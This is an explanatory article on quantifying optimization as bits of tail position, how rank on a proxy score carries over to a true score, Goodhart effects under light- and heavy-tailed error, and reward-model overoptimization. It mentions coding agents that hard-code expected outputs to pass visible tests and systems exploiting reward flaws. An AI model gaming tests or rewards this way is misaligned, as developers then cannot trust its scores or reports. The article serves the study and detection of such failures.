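# How the choice of scoring function changes where an action falls in the tail

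## What does it mean to say that an action lies in the tail?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, optimization often means steering toward outcomes that rank high by some standard, as chess programs, engineers and natural selection all do. To gauge how strongly a system has optimized, an observer can compare its action with ordinary actions it might have taken instead, and ask what share of them would have done at least as well. The action is unremarkable if half of them would have, but if only one in a million would have, it lies far out in the tail of the distribution, and luck is a poor explanation for it.

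But "at least as well" presupposes a standard, and a different standard can give a completely different answer. There is also no settled theory to rely on. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research wiki on the theory of agents, lists the lack of an accepted formal definition of an optimizing system as a core research problem.

### The measure

The *reference distribution* is the fixed set, or probability distribution, of alternative actions that serves for comparison. A *score* is any function that assigns each action a number and so puts the actions in order. The *tail position* of an action x under a score u is the share of the reference distribution that scores at least as well as x:

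t(x) = P_ref{ y : u(y) ≥ u(x) }

A small share means an extreme action. Because interesting shares are often tiny, it is convenient to take a logarithm and count in *bits*:

bits(x) = −log₂ P_ref{ y : u(y) ≥ u(x) }

Each time the share of alternatives that match an action halves, the action gains one bit. An action has 1 bit if half the alternatives match it, 10 bits if one in 1,024 does, and about 20 bits if one in a million does.

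The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the formula in *Optimization* (2008) as a way to quantify the power of a mind or of anything that behaves like one. His example was a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange its atoms make a vehicle of any kind, and most rearrangements of the air conditioner's parts would stop it from working. The formula measures optimization by degree. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster and safer designs exist, but its designers still had to hit a very small target.

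In a second essay a month later, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky separated the two ingredients, a preference ordering and a measure over the space of possible outcomes (for a finite set, a count). The outcome alone determines neither. A different reference distribution or ordering would give a different number of bits. From here on, the reference distribution stays fixed and only the score varies. Yudkowsky also treated the ordering as something to infer when it is not known, which is a separate problem.

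He read the number of bits as a degree of surprise, meaning how improbable so good a result would be without optimization. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a high figure isn't enough to show that an optimizer was at work. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the situation would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The number of bits describes where the action fell, but inferring its cause also requires considering what an optimizer would have done.

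*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training language models on ranks, proves that when scores have no ties, actions drawn from the reference distribution have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A random draw therefore has a one-in-two chance of at least 1 bit and a one-in-four chance of at least 2. The average is about 1.44 bits, so a value near that is typical of an action picked at random.

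### Three scores for one answer

Three kinds of score matter when the system is a trained one, and different people hold them.

A *training proxy* is the score that training or selection uses. It may be a set of visible tests or a reward model, which is a model trained on comparisons to predict which response people, or another model, would prefer. The developer can compute it at will, and training or selection has already favored actions that score well on it. A *held-out evaluator* is a score that the developer keeps out of training and selection and uses only to check the result. A *guessed objective* is what an observer supposes the system is trying to achieve, based on watching it. The observer can calculate how well an action meets this objective without access to the training, but has no guarantee that the objective played any part in producing the action.

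*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting cheating by coding agents, uses both of the first two. The agent can open and even edit the file of visible tests, while other tests stay hidden. An agent that copies the expected outputs into its program, instead of writing a general solution, can pass every visible test but will probably fail a hidden one. Balashankar and colleagues used a similar arrangement with reward models, training language models against one and judging the results with a larger one.

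An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Someone asks a coding assistant to fix a faulty function. The assistant drafts 1,000 answers, which form the reference distribution, and a program submits the one that a reward model scores highest. An auditor runs hidden tests on all the drafts and ranks them by the fraction of tests passed. An outside observer notices that the submitted edit looks small, guesses that the assistant aims to change as little code as possible, and ranks the drafts by the number of lines altered.

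| Score | Kind | Rank of the submitted answer | Tail position | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Training proxy | 1st | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| Hidden tests | Held-out evaluator | 350th | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Smallest change to the code | Guessed objective | 20th | 0.02 | 5.6 |

We learn little from the 9.97 bits, because the top-ranked draft of 1,000 always gets log₂ 1,000 bits on the score used to rank them, however good or bad it is. On the hidden tests, the answer does about as well as a draft picked at random. The 5.6 bits are harder to interpret. Only one draft in fifty changes so little code, yet nobody told the assistant to keep its edits small. The reward model may happen to favor short edits, in which case the answer's high rank for small edits is a by-product of its high rank on reward. Or the observer may have tried several scores and kept the one that gave the most impressive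 result.

These ranks are exact if the 1,000 drafts are themselves the reference distribution. If the drafts are a sample of everything the assistant might have written, each share is an estimate. Balashankar and colleagues give a bound on the error. With K independent samples, the estimated share is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2K) of the true one for every answer at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. This error matters little for the answer in 350th place, whose true figure lies between about 1.3 and 1.7 bits. For the answer in first place, the bound guarantees only that the true figure is at least 4.5 bits. A calculation made for the best of 1,000 independent draws puts it above 8.3 bits with the same confidence. Extreme tails take many samples to measure, and the 100 responses per prompt that Balashankar and colleagues drew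 cannot show a tail thinner than one in a hundred, or 6.6 bits.

### What moves a rank and what leaves it alone

Balashankar and colleagues state as a lemma that any strictly increasing transformation of a reward leaves all the ranks unchanged. For example, doubling every score, adding ten to each, or taking the logarithm of positive scores doesn't change how any two answers compare. This is useful because a reward model's raw scores have no natural unit. When the same researchers used a helpfulness reward model to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, the relation between raw score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. Ranks put such scores on one scale. They also let an auditor compare a reward-model score with a test pass rate and a count of altered lines, which share no unit.

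Even a small change to the score can move an action out of the tail if it reorders the answers. If the reward drops by a point for each line an answer adds, the top answer may fall to 40th place and a terse draft may take its position. Changing the score's sign causes the most drastic reordering, a full reversal. With no ties, the answer in place k among 1,000 moves to place 1,001 − k. The submitted answer, 1st on the reward model, becomes 1,000th, and its 9.97 bits become zero because every draft scores at least as well as it does. The same action is therefore in the extreme tail of one score and as ordinary as an action can be on the opposite score.

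Ties cap the number of bits an answer can get. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 drafts pass every hidden test. Each of them ties with the other 299, so its tail position is 0.3, and no answer can get more than 1.7 bits, however well written it is. The cap is the same whether the score is pass/fail or the fraction of tests passed, because the same 300 drafts get the top score either way. The submitted answer's 1.5 bits are therefore not far below the maximum for these tests. Part of the contrast with 9.97 bits on the reward model comes from the coarseness of the tests, and a harder set might raise or lower the answer's rank.

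Merging grades can also reduce the number of bits. The answer in 350th place fails at least one test. If the auditor records only pass or fail, it is one of 700 failures tied at the bottom. All 1,000 drafts then score at least as well, so it falls from 1.5 bits to 0. The lemma does not cover rounding a score, because rounding is not strictly increasing.

Researchers also treat ties differently. Yudkowsky's formula counts every tie against the action. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which would put each of the 300 perfect answers at a tail position of 0.15, or 2.7 bits. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), which presents another method that trains on ranks, uses the share of reference answers that score no higher than the given one. That share is 1 for a perfect answer, so converting the remaining share, 0, into bits would give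 infinity. The three conventions nearly agree when scores are fine-grained but differ when scores take only a few values, and Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version of their method for that case. Bits from two studies are comparable only if both treated ties the same way.

### Maximizers and satisficers

A *maximizer* picks the available action with the highest score, while a *satisficer* accepts any action whose score passes a threshold. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) trace the second idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1955 described an agent that searches for an alternative meeting its aspiration level instead of optimizing.

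Maximizing is only loosely linked to extreme tail positions, and satisficing to moderate ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 drafts clear a satisficer's threshold, and it takes one of them at random. Its choice always lies at least 3.3 bits into the tail, and averages about 4.7. A maximizer that sees only four randomly drawn drafts and submits the best of them averages about 3.0 bits. The satisficer lands further out because its threshold is demanding and the maximizer has few drafts to choose from. A single tail position therefore cannot identify the rule behind a choice, even when everyone agrees on the score. On a pass/fail score the two rules are equivalent, since both accept any answer that passes, provided one is available.

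### Why not measure utility instead?

An action's rank doesn't show how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with three options. Reaching the second best seems a greater feat if it is nearly as good as the best and far better than the worst than if it barely beats the worst, yet the formula gives 0.58 bits in both cases. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion post, raises the same worry about advanced AI, arguing that a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is no cause for fear. A reply defended the measure. If half of all solutions already score at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, another hundred bits add almost nothing to the score because the problem leaves little to gain, not because the measure is faulty. This defense seems right as far as it goes,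 but bits measure only how rare a result is, so someone who wants to know how much good or harm it does must look at the score itself.

Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Take five outcomes, from A (worst) to E (best), and compare a gamble with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D against one with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Which gamble is better depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B, and the ordering doesn't include that information. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* makes this objection to any measure built on orderings. Averaging the bits of the possible outcomes treats bits as values, and the averages can be misleading. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle one for certain yields a utility of 3 and 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between the worst and the best yields an expected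 utility of only 2 but an average of 0.79 bits.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that judging a plan with uncertain results requires a *utility function*, a score over outcomes whose expected value the agent is supposed to maximize. One can then count the plans with equal or greater expected utility. This still gives a rank, but it is a rank among plans, and it depends partly on how far apart the outcomes' utilities are. A comment under *How to measure optimisation power* gives the standard example of two investors, one who cares about money and one who cares about the logarithm of money. They rank all certain payoffs the same way but rank lotteries differently.

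In 2023 Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried to go further and build the utilities into the measure. An obstacle appears at once. By the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximized expected utility, but the theorem fixes the utility function only up to its unit and zero point, much as with scales of temperature. A sound measure must not depend on either. Their first idea, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, was to count every utility from the worst outcome upward, and to ask what fraction of the expected total comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This survives a change of unit or zero point, but it depends on what one lists as the worst outcome. With utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome earns 0.81 bits. Add an imaginary fourth outcome with a utility of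 −1,000 and no chance of occurring, and it earns 1.58. (The two authors describe such additions as pushing the measure arbitrarily low. By their own definition it tends instead to the plain rank measure, since the gaps between the real outcomes shrink to nothing beside the imaginary one.)

They then turned the question around and listed what any acceptable measure should satisfy. It takes three inputs: a default distribution over outcomes, the distribution that the action brings about, and a utility function. They set six formal requirements:

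1. The measure varies continuously with its inputs.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves it unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
4. It is zero when the action leaves expected utility where it was.
5. It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
6. For a probabilistic mixture of two results, it is the corresponding average of their two values.

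A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be interesting, and in particular that it not merely repeat expected utility. The first six requirements nearly rule out such a measure. The sixth requires the measure to be the average of some function of outcomes. The fifth requires that function to order gambles exactly as the original utility function does, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem it can differ from the original only in its unit and zero point. The fourth sets the zero at the default. The measure must therefore be the gain in expected utility over the default, in some unit. That unit may depend on the default distribution and the utilities, so an interesting measure could conceivably come from the choice of unit, and the paper calls its result moderately strong evidence against one, not a refutation.

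Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the others. It fails continuity because of the same problem with ties. As an inferior outcome gradually improves, the number of bits stays constant until that outcome equals the one achieved, then drops abruptly.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, suggested giving up the sixth requirement instead. His score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a neutral way to measure how far one probability distribution departs from another. An action's score is the smallest divergence from the default distribution that would have produced an expected utility at least as high. An action that changes the distribution greatly but raises expected utility only slightly scores low, because a smaller change would have done as well. A matching term counts losses as negative. The score meets the first five requirements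 and captures more than the gain in expected utility, but the user must supply a whole utility function, while the tail position needs only an ordering.

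## How far does a high rank on one score carry over to another?

In the invented coding example, one answer ranked 1st of 1,000 on the reward model and 350th on the hidden tests. Whether such a gap is surprising depends on how closely the two scores agree over ordinary answers. That agreement is usually summarized by the correlation ρ, which is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. For one well-behaved family of scores, ρ alone is enough to work out how a rank on one score carries over to the other.

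### Two normal scores

Let u and w be the two scores, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference distribution. Suppose that together they follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve. The second score then splits into a part that follows the first and a part that has nothing to do with it:

w = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) · e

Here e is another standard normal variable, independent of u. An action with u = z therefore has an expected second score of ρz, with variance 1 − ρ².

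To turn this into a rank, draw a rival action at random from the reference distribution. The action's percentile on w is the chance that it beats the rival. The difference between their scores is normal, with mean ρz and variance (1 − ρ²) + 1, so on average

percentile on w = Φ(ρz / √(2 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For an action at the 99.9th percentile of the first score, about 10 bits into the tail, z is 3.09. Its prospects on the second score are as follows.

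| ρ | Average percentile on w | Median percentile on w | Chance of landing below w's median | Chance of landing in w's top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 67 | 73 | 26% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 88 | 94 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 98 | 99.3 | 0.002% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 99.7 | 99.8 | practically 0 | 31% |

At ρ = 0.5, an action at the cutoff for the top 0.1% of one score (3.09) has an expected second score of 1.545. This is halfway between the median of 0 and the cutoff, so the action is as likely to fall below the median on the second score as above the cutoff. Its average percentile on the second score is lower than its median percentile because a high percentile can fall much further than it can rise. Even at ρ = 0.95, an action at the cutoff on one score misses the top 0.1% of the other more than two times in three.

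If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, they agree on which of two random actions is better two times in three. At ρ = 0.8, they agree about four times in five.

With ρ = 0.5, an action at the 99.9th percentile of the first score lands at or below the 65th percentile of the second about 9% of the time. At that correlation, the submitted answer's 350th place on the hidden tests would be bad luck, and it doesn't prove that the reward model and the tests are unrelated.

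The table assumes normal scores, but because it depends only on ranks, it also holds for any pair of scores that strictly increasing transformations can turn into a bivariate normal pair, with ρ measured after the transformation. Some evidence also suggests that the assumption suits reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that optimizing against them works much like picking among independent normal draws with noisy feedback.

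### Why the second rank falls back

The drop from the 99.9th percentile to the 88th is *regression to the mean*, which Francis Galton described in the nineteenth century when he compared the heights of parents and children. An action reaches z = 3.09 on u partly through qualities that also raise its score on w and partly through qualities that don't affect w, and only the first kind carries over. Likewise, the top actions on w drop just as far on u.

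The loss is steeper when counted in bits. At ρ = 0.5, an action with 10 bits on the first score typically has about 4 on the second, and an action with 30 bits typically has about 9.5. In the far tail, the number of bits grows roughly with the square of z, so the typical fraction of bits that carries over falls toward ρ², which is a quarter here. For normal scores with a positive correlation, harder selection on one score still always raises the average percentile on the other. An action that is one in a billion on u averages nearly the 99th percentile on w.

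In practice a system picks the best action in a batch, and that action's exact percentile varies from batch to batch. When actions are ranked by u, statisticians call the w score of the action at a given rank the *concomitant* of that order statistic. For normal scores, the expected concomitant of the top action is ρ times the expected top score. The best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 on u, so at ρ = 0.5 it averages 1.62 on w. Its average percentile on w is about 89, compared with 88 for an action exactly at the 99.9th percentile of u.

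The *tail-dependence coefficient* measures how far the extremes of two scores coincide. It is the fraction of actions in the top share q of the first score that are also in the top share q of the second, in the limit as q shrinks to zero. For normal scores it is zero whenever ρ is below 1, so the two sets of top actions barely overlap when q is small enough. At ρ = 0.5, the overlap is 24% for the top 5%, 13% for the top 1% and 5.4% for the top 0.1%. That last figure is still 54 times what unrelated scores would give, so a coefficient of zero doesn't mean that the tails are independent.

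The two scores are also less correlated among the actions that rank highest on u. Within the top 0.1% on u, a correlation of 0.8 over all actions shrinks to about 0.33, and one of 0.5 shrinks to 0.15, because these actions differ little on u and most of their variation in w comes from the part independent of u. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when the goal and the error in its proxy are both normal, this correlation goes to zero as the cutoff rises, though extremely slowly. They treat this as a very weak form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An auditor who compares two scores only on a system's best outputs will therefore find them far less correlated than they are over all outputs.

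### How noise lowers the correlation

Two scores may disagree because they value different things, or because one of them is a poor measurement of the same thing. Suppose that a proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and let ε² be the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the resulting correlation:

ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²)

An error with 56% of the goal's variance lowers ρ to 0.8, and one with three times the goal's variance lowers it to 0.5. If two scores are noisy readings of the same quantity, with independent errors, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that quantity. For example, two scores that each have equal noise and signal variance have a correlation of 0.71 with the quantity but only 0.5 with each other.

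An auditor can partly undo this when the noise is in the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator measures exactly what the system maximizes, but with three times as much noise variance as signal variance. An action at the 99.9th percentile will rank at the 88th on average in a single reading. If the auditor ranks every action by the mean of nine independent readings, ε² falls from 3 to 1/3, ρ rises to 0.87, and the action's average percentile rises to 99. When the noise is in the proxy, however, selection has already favored actions with lucky errors, so measuring the chosen action again only reveals that luck raised its score.

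The error may also depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where the goal and error are jointly normal and covary. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still grows without limit as selection on the proxy gets stricter. This fits the earlier formula, since the covariance only changes the value of ρ, and the condition on the variances keeps ρ positive. The correlation within the selected slice again goes to zero, and they call this combination benign.

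### The same correlation with a different tail

All of this assumes that the scores are *jointly* normal, which makes the relation between them the same in the tail as in the middle. A correlation alone doesn't guarantee this, because it averages over the whole reference distribution, and extreme actions are a very small part of that distribution.

In the normal example with ρ = 0.8, reversing the sign of w for the actions in the top 0.1% on u lowers the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.78. But an action at the 99.9th percentile of u then averages the 2nd percentile on w instead of the 98th. Someone who checks the correlation on 1,000 random actions has a 37% chance of drawing none of the altered actions.

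A high rank can also carry over more often than under a normal distribution. If the two scores follow a bivariate Student distribution (a bell curve with thicker tails) with four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, their tail-dependence coefficient is 0.25. This means even very far into the tail, about a quarter of the top actions on one score are also at the top of the other.

What one needs in place of ρ is a curve. Let Q(p) be the average true score of actions at percentile p of the proxy. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build on a known identity for the best of N independent draws, whose average true score is

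V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(p) · N·p^(N−1) dp

The weight N·p^(N−1) concentrates near p = 1 as N grows. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the proxy's top 1% nearly half the time. If Q never falls, drawing more candidates never lowers the average true score V(N), so if V(N) turns down somewhere, Q must too. The same researchers bound how much a hidden defect can matter. If two curves differ only in the top 0.1%, their best-of-10 results differ by at most 1% of the range of the true score, but their best-of-1,000 results can differ by as much as 63%. Tests on small batches are therefore poor evidence of how selection from large ones will perform.

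El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm that adjusts its suggestions to a user's replies. The proxy underestimates how much past suggestions change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. They present this as suggestive and not as evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that the setting with the best proxy score can do very badly on the goal even when the two are strongly correlated.

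Normal curves don't prevent this, provided that they differ between good and bad actions. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider answers that are either correct or wrong, with normal reward-model scores in each group. Correct answers have the higher mean, but wrong answers have the wider spread. With few candidates the difference in means decides who wins. With many, the spread decides, and the chance of picking a correct answer eventually falls to zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

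n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

candidates, where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct and wrong answers. If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations 1 and 1.25, the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 73% of the time, yet the wrong answers catch up at around 3,000 candidates. Improving the average ranking would postpone this without preventing it.

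Correlation between the proxy and true scores limits the damage from mild selection. An author's note under the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a theorem of this kind by Cassidy Laidlaw, which combines a minimum correlation with a limit on the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved from the reference distribution. Selecting the top share q produces a divergence of 1/q − 1. With standardized scores and a correlation of 0.8, a standard inequality then guarantees that the average true score is at most 1.9 standard deviations below the average proxy score after selecting the top 10%. If proxy scores are normally distributed, they average 1.75 in that slice, so the average true score can fall at most about 0.15 standard deviations below its starting average. For the top 0.1%, the inequality allows a gap of 20 standard deviations, which is too large to be a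 useful guarantee.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

The bounds above cover the worst case. Predicting what will happen in the tail requires an assumption about the error. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true score and X is the error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a system that takes a random action from those with U above a threshold t, and let t rise without limit. They assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean. Under these assumptions, they prove two theorems with opposite results.

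- *Light-tailed error.* If the chance that X exceeds t + 1 becomes a vanishing fraction of the chance that it exceeds t, and V has no upper bound, the average of V grows without limit.
- *Heavy-tailed error.* Suppose that X is subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. Suppose also that V has a much thinner tail: the chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by t^p for some p > 1, becomes negligible beside the chance that X exceeds t. Then the average of V returns to what it was before any selection.

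The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which grew into this paper, explains the difference by comparing how likely different ways of reaching a high total are. Suppose that U must reach 6. If V and X are standard normal, two 3s are about 8,000 times as likely as a 6 and a 0, so a high proxy score usually comes with a good share of real quality. If their densities fall off as exp(−√|x|), the 6 and 0 are nearly three times as likely as the two 3s, and this ratio grows with the total. A high score then tends to come entirely from one source, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail.

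The effect on ranks is clearest when V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, because its value is then also its percentile. Gui and colleagues derive the limits for a bounded true score with independent error. If the error has 1.5 times the variance of V, the correlation ρ is 0.63 whatever the shape of the error's distribution. With normal error, the average percentile on V climbs toward 100 as selection gets harder. With Laplace error, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off at 77. With Student error, it rises for a while and then falls back to 50.

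Gui and colleagues conclude that the tail of the error distribution determines whether selection fails, and that the correlation determines how many candidates it takes. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, Student error with six or fewer degrees of freedom made the true score turn down at all six correlations they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true score kept rising throughout, although in theory it must eventually fall, because a simulation with a finite batch can't rule out a downturn at a larger size.

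El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal and the error both follow power laws, the correlation between proxy and goal within the top slice goes to 1 if the goal has the thicker tail and turns negative if the error does. When a power-law error has to exceed a high threshold, it tends to overshoot by an amount proportional to that threshold. Among actions that clear a high bar on the proxy, those that score poorly on the goal needed a larger error to clear it, so they tend to overshoot more and end up with higher proxy scores. In one of their examples, the reversal appears only at about 22 bits, or one action in four million, so few audits would see it.

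#### What if the error depends on the goal?

Critics of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* challenged its assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the true score. One commenter argued that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. For example, smiling faces are a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of lifeless copies of smiling faces, and that failure doesn't resemble random noise. Another objected to the word "catastrophic", since a return to the average leaves us where we started. The authors replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that no worse result is possible under independence. Independent error can therefore give an action that ranks at the top on the proxy an ordinary rank on the true score, but the error must depend on the true score to make that rank systematically low.

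The assumption is harder to weaken than it looks. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. If its spread were also the same at every value, selecting harder on the proxy would raise V without limit. Instead, V stays bounded, because almost every very high proxy score belongs to an action with V between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because actions near the top of that range need the smallest error to reach a given score. The top action on the proxy is around the 84th percentile of V because the proxy measures actions with V above 1 without error, so they get no boost.

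Gui and colleagues prove a more general version. When the proxy's error is normal but its spread depends on the true score, extreme selection on the proxy favors actions with whichever true score is measured most noisily. If the worst actions are measured most noisily, the selected action will be among the worst. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

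When the error depends on the goal, a lighter-tailed error can lower the goal more than a heavier-tailed one, contrary to the usual advice. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and a low goal makes a large error more likely. When the proxy has to exceed ten times the smallest possible error, the average goal falls to roughly 0.01 for one power-law error and to 0.001 for another with a lighter tail.

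Proxies can also fail without noise. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model in which resources are limited and a proxy counts only some of the features that matter. Let the true score be x + y, the proxy x alone, and the resource limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. Maximizing the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, because raising y would use resources that could raise x. If the reference distribution is uniform over the combinations that meet this limit, that point has the highest possible x, but about 42% of combinations do at least as well on x + y.

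#### Do heavy tails matter if only ranks count?

Kwa and colleagues' better-known result concerns reinforcement learning, where developers commonly penalize a model for drifting from its starting distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over that distribution, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence. These policies make extreme rewards slightly more frequent. A reward of t that occurs c/t of the time adds about c to the average, while the divergence it adds approaches zero as t grows.

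Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this work in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They use a different penalty, Rényi divergence of order above 1, which more heavily penalizes making rare responses much more common. They prove that limiting this divergence caps the gain in average proxy reward for a wide class of heavy tails, but the cap doesn't guarantee any improvement in the true score.

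Their experiments also show a case where ranks alone don't determine the outcome. They made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to a power as high as 10 while keeping its sign, which leaves the order of all responses unchanged. Training with the Kullback–Leibler penalty became unstable on the stretched reward because such training averages raw rewards. The stretch doesn't affect selection by rank, which depends on how the error compares with the true score among the top actions.

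Whether real errors are heavy-tailed is an open question. When a commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* asked why error should have a heavier tail than utility, the reply cited how common Goodhart's law is and the very high scores that systems often reach by exploiting flaws in their rewards. It also conceded that a reward model might make smaller errors if it were as capable as the system it judges and continually updated. Kwa and colleagues found that an open reward model's scores on ordinary generated text were roughly normal, and they suspect that optimizing such models can still do harm because error and utility are dependent.

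### A maximizer that looks like a satisficer

Suppose a system maximizes u, and an observer who doesn't know this ranks its actions on w over many decisions. Each action is at the 99.9th percentile of u, and the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ = 0.5. The actions' average percentile on w is then about 88, so the system looks competent to the observer but doesn't seem to be optimizing hard.

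A satisficer that picks at random from the top share q of actions on w has an average percentile of 100 × (1 − q/2). This equals the maximizer's average, the 88th percentile, when q is 24% (at ρ = 0.8, the matching q is 3.4%). A weaker maximizer of w that takes the best of seven random draws averages the 87.5th percentile. Collecting more decisions doesn't help an observer who only averages them tell the three apart, because their averages are almost the same.

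The full distributions of ranks are different.

| Rank on w | Maximizer of u | Satisficer on w, top 24% | Best of 7 on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Top 1% | 18% | 4% | 7% |
| Top 10% | 62% | 41% | 52% |
| Top 24% | 84% | 100% | 86% |
| Below the median | 3.7% | 0% | 0.8% |

The maximizer of u more often scores very high on w and more often scores badly. The satisficer never goes below its threshold, so one action outside the top 24% rules it out. About one in six of the maximizer's actions falls outside the top 24%, so an observer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 17 independent decisions. Ruling out the best-of-seven system takes longer because its actions can fall anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 decisions, though, the maximizer of u should reach the top 1% of w about 18 times and the best-of-seven system about 7 times, a difference large enough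 that random variation would rarely obscure it.

This can rule out a satisficer with one fixed threshold, but a satisficer whose threshold varies between tasks is much harder to rule out. For the maximizer, higher percentiles on w are steadily more frequent, up to a point about six standard deviations out, and a mix of satisficers with different thresholds can reproduce any pattern that rises in this way. In practice, ranks on w alone could then never distinguish the maximizer from such a mix. Ranks on u would distinguish them quickly, because the maximizer is at the 99.9th percentile every time while either kind of satisficer averages only around the 70th, but the observer would have to think of scoring the actions on u.

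## What happens when one reward model picks the response and another ranks it?

The percentiles so far come from assumed distributions. Language models allow a direct test, because a researcher can draw thousands of responses to one prompt, choose among them with one reward model and score the choice with another.

Human judgments would be the natural second score, but collecting them for thousands of responses is too expensive, so researchers usually use a large reward model instead. This *gold* model labels which response it scores higher in each of many pairs, and researchers train a smaller model, the proxy, on those labels. The proxy then selects responses, and the gold model scores them as the held-out evaluator. This design measures how much selecting for high proxy scores also raises gold scores, but not how well gold scores match human judgments.

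### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is *best-of-n* selection: draw n responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected responses from the reference distribution has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Without ties, the winner's proxy percentile p has the density n·p^(n−1), as used earlier for the best of N draws. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over winners, log n + (n − 1)·E[log p]. Since E[log p] = −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Ties make the true divergence smaller than this formula gives.

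For 1,000 candidates, the divergence is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, and the winner's tail position on the proxy averages 10.8 bits. The gap stays at about 2.3 bits for any large n, so adding 2.3 to a published divergence in bits gives the winner's average tail position on the proxy. This conversion works only for best-of-n selection.

### The gold score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main runs, each proxy trained on 90,000 comparisons, where the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. As selection by proxy score grew stricter, the average proxy score kept rising, while the average gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

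With d for the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the gold gain over the starting model:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

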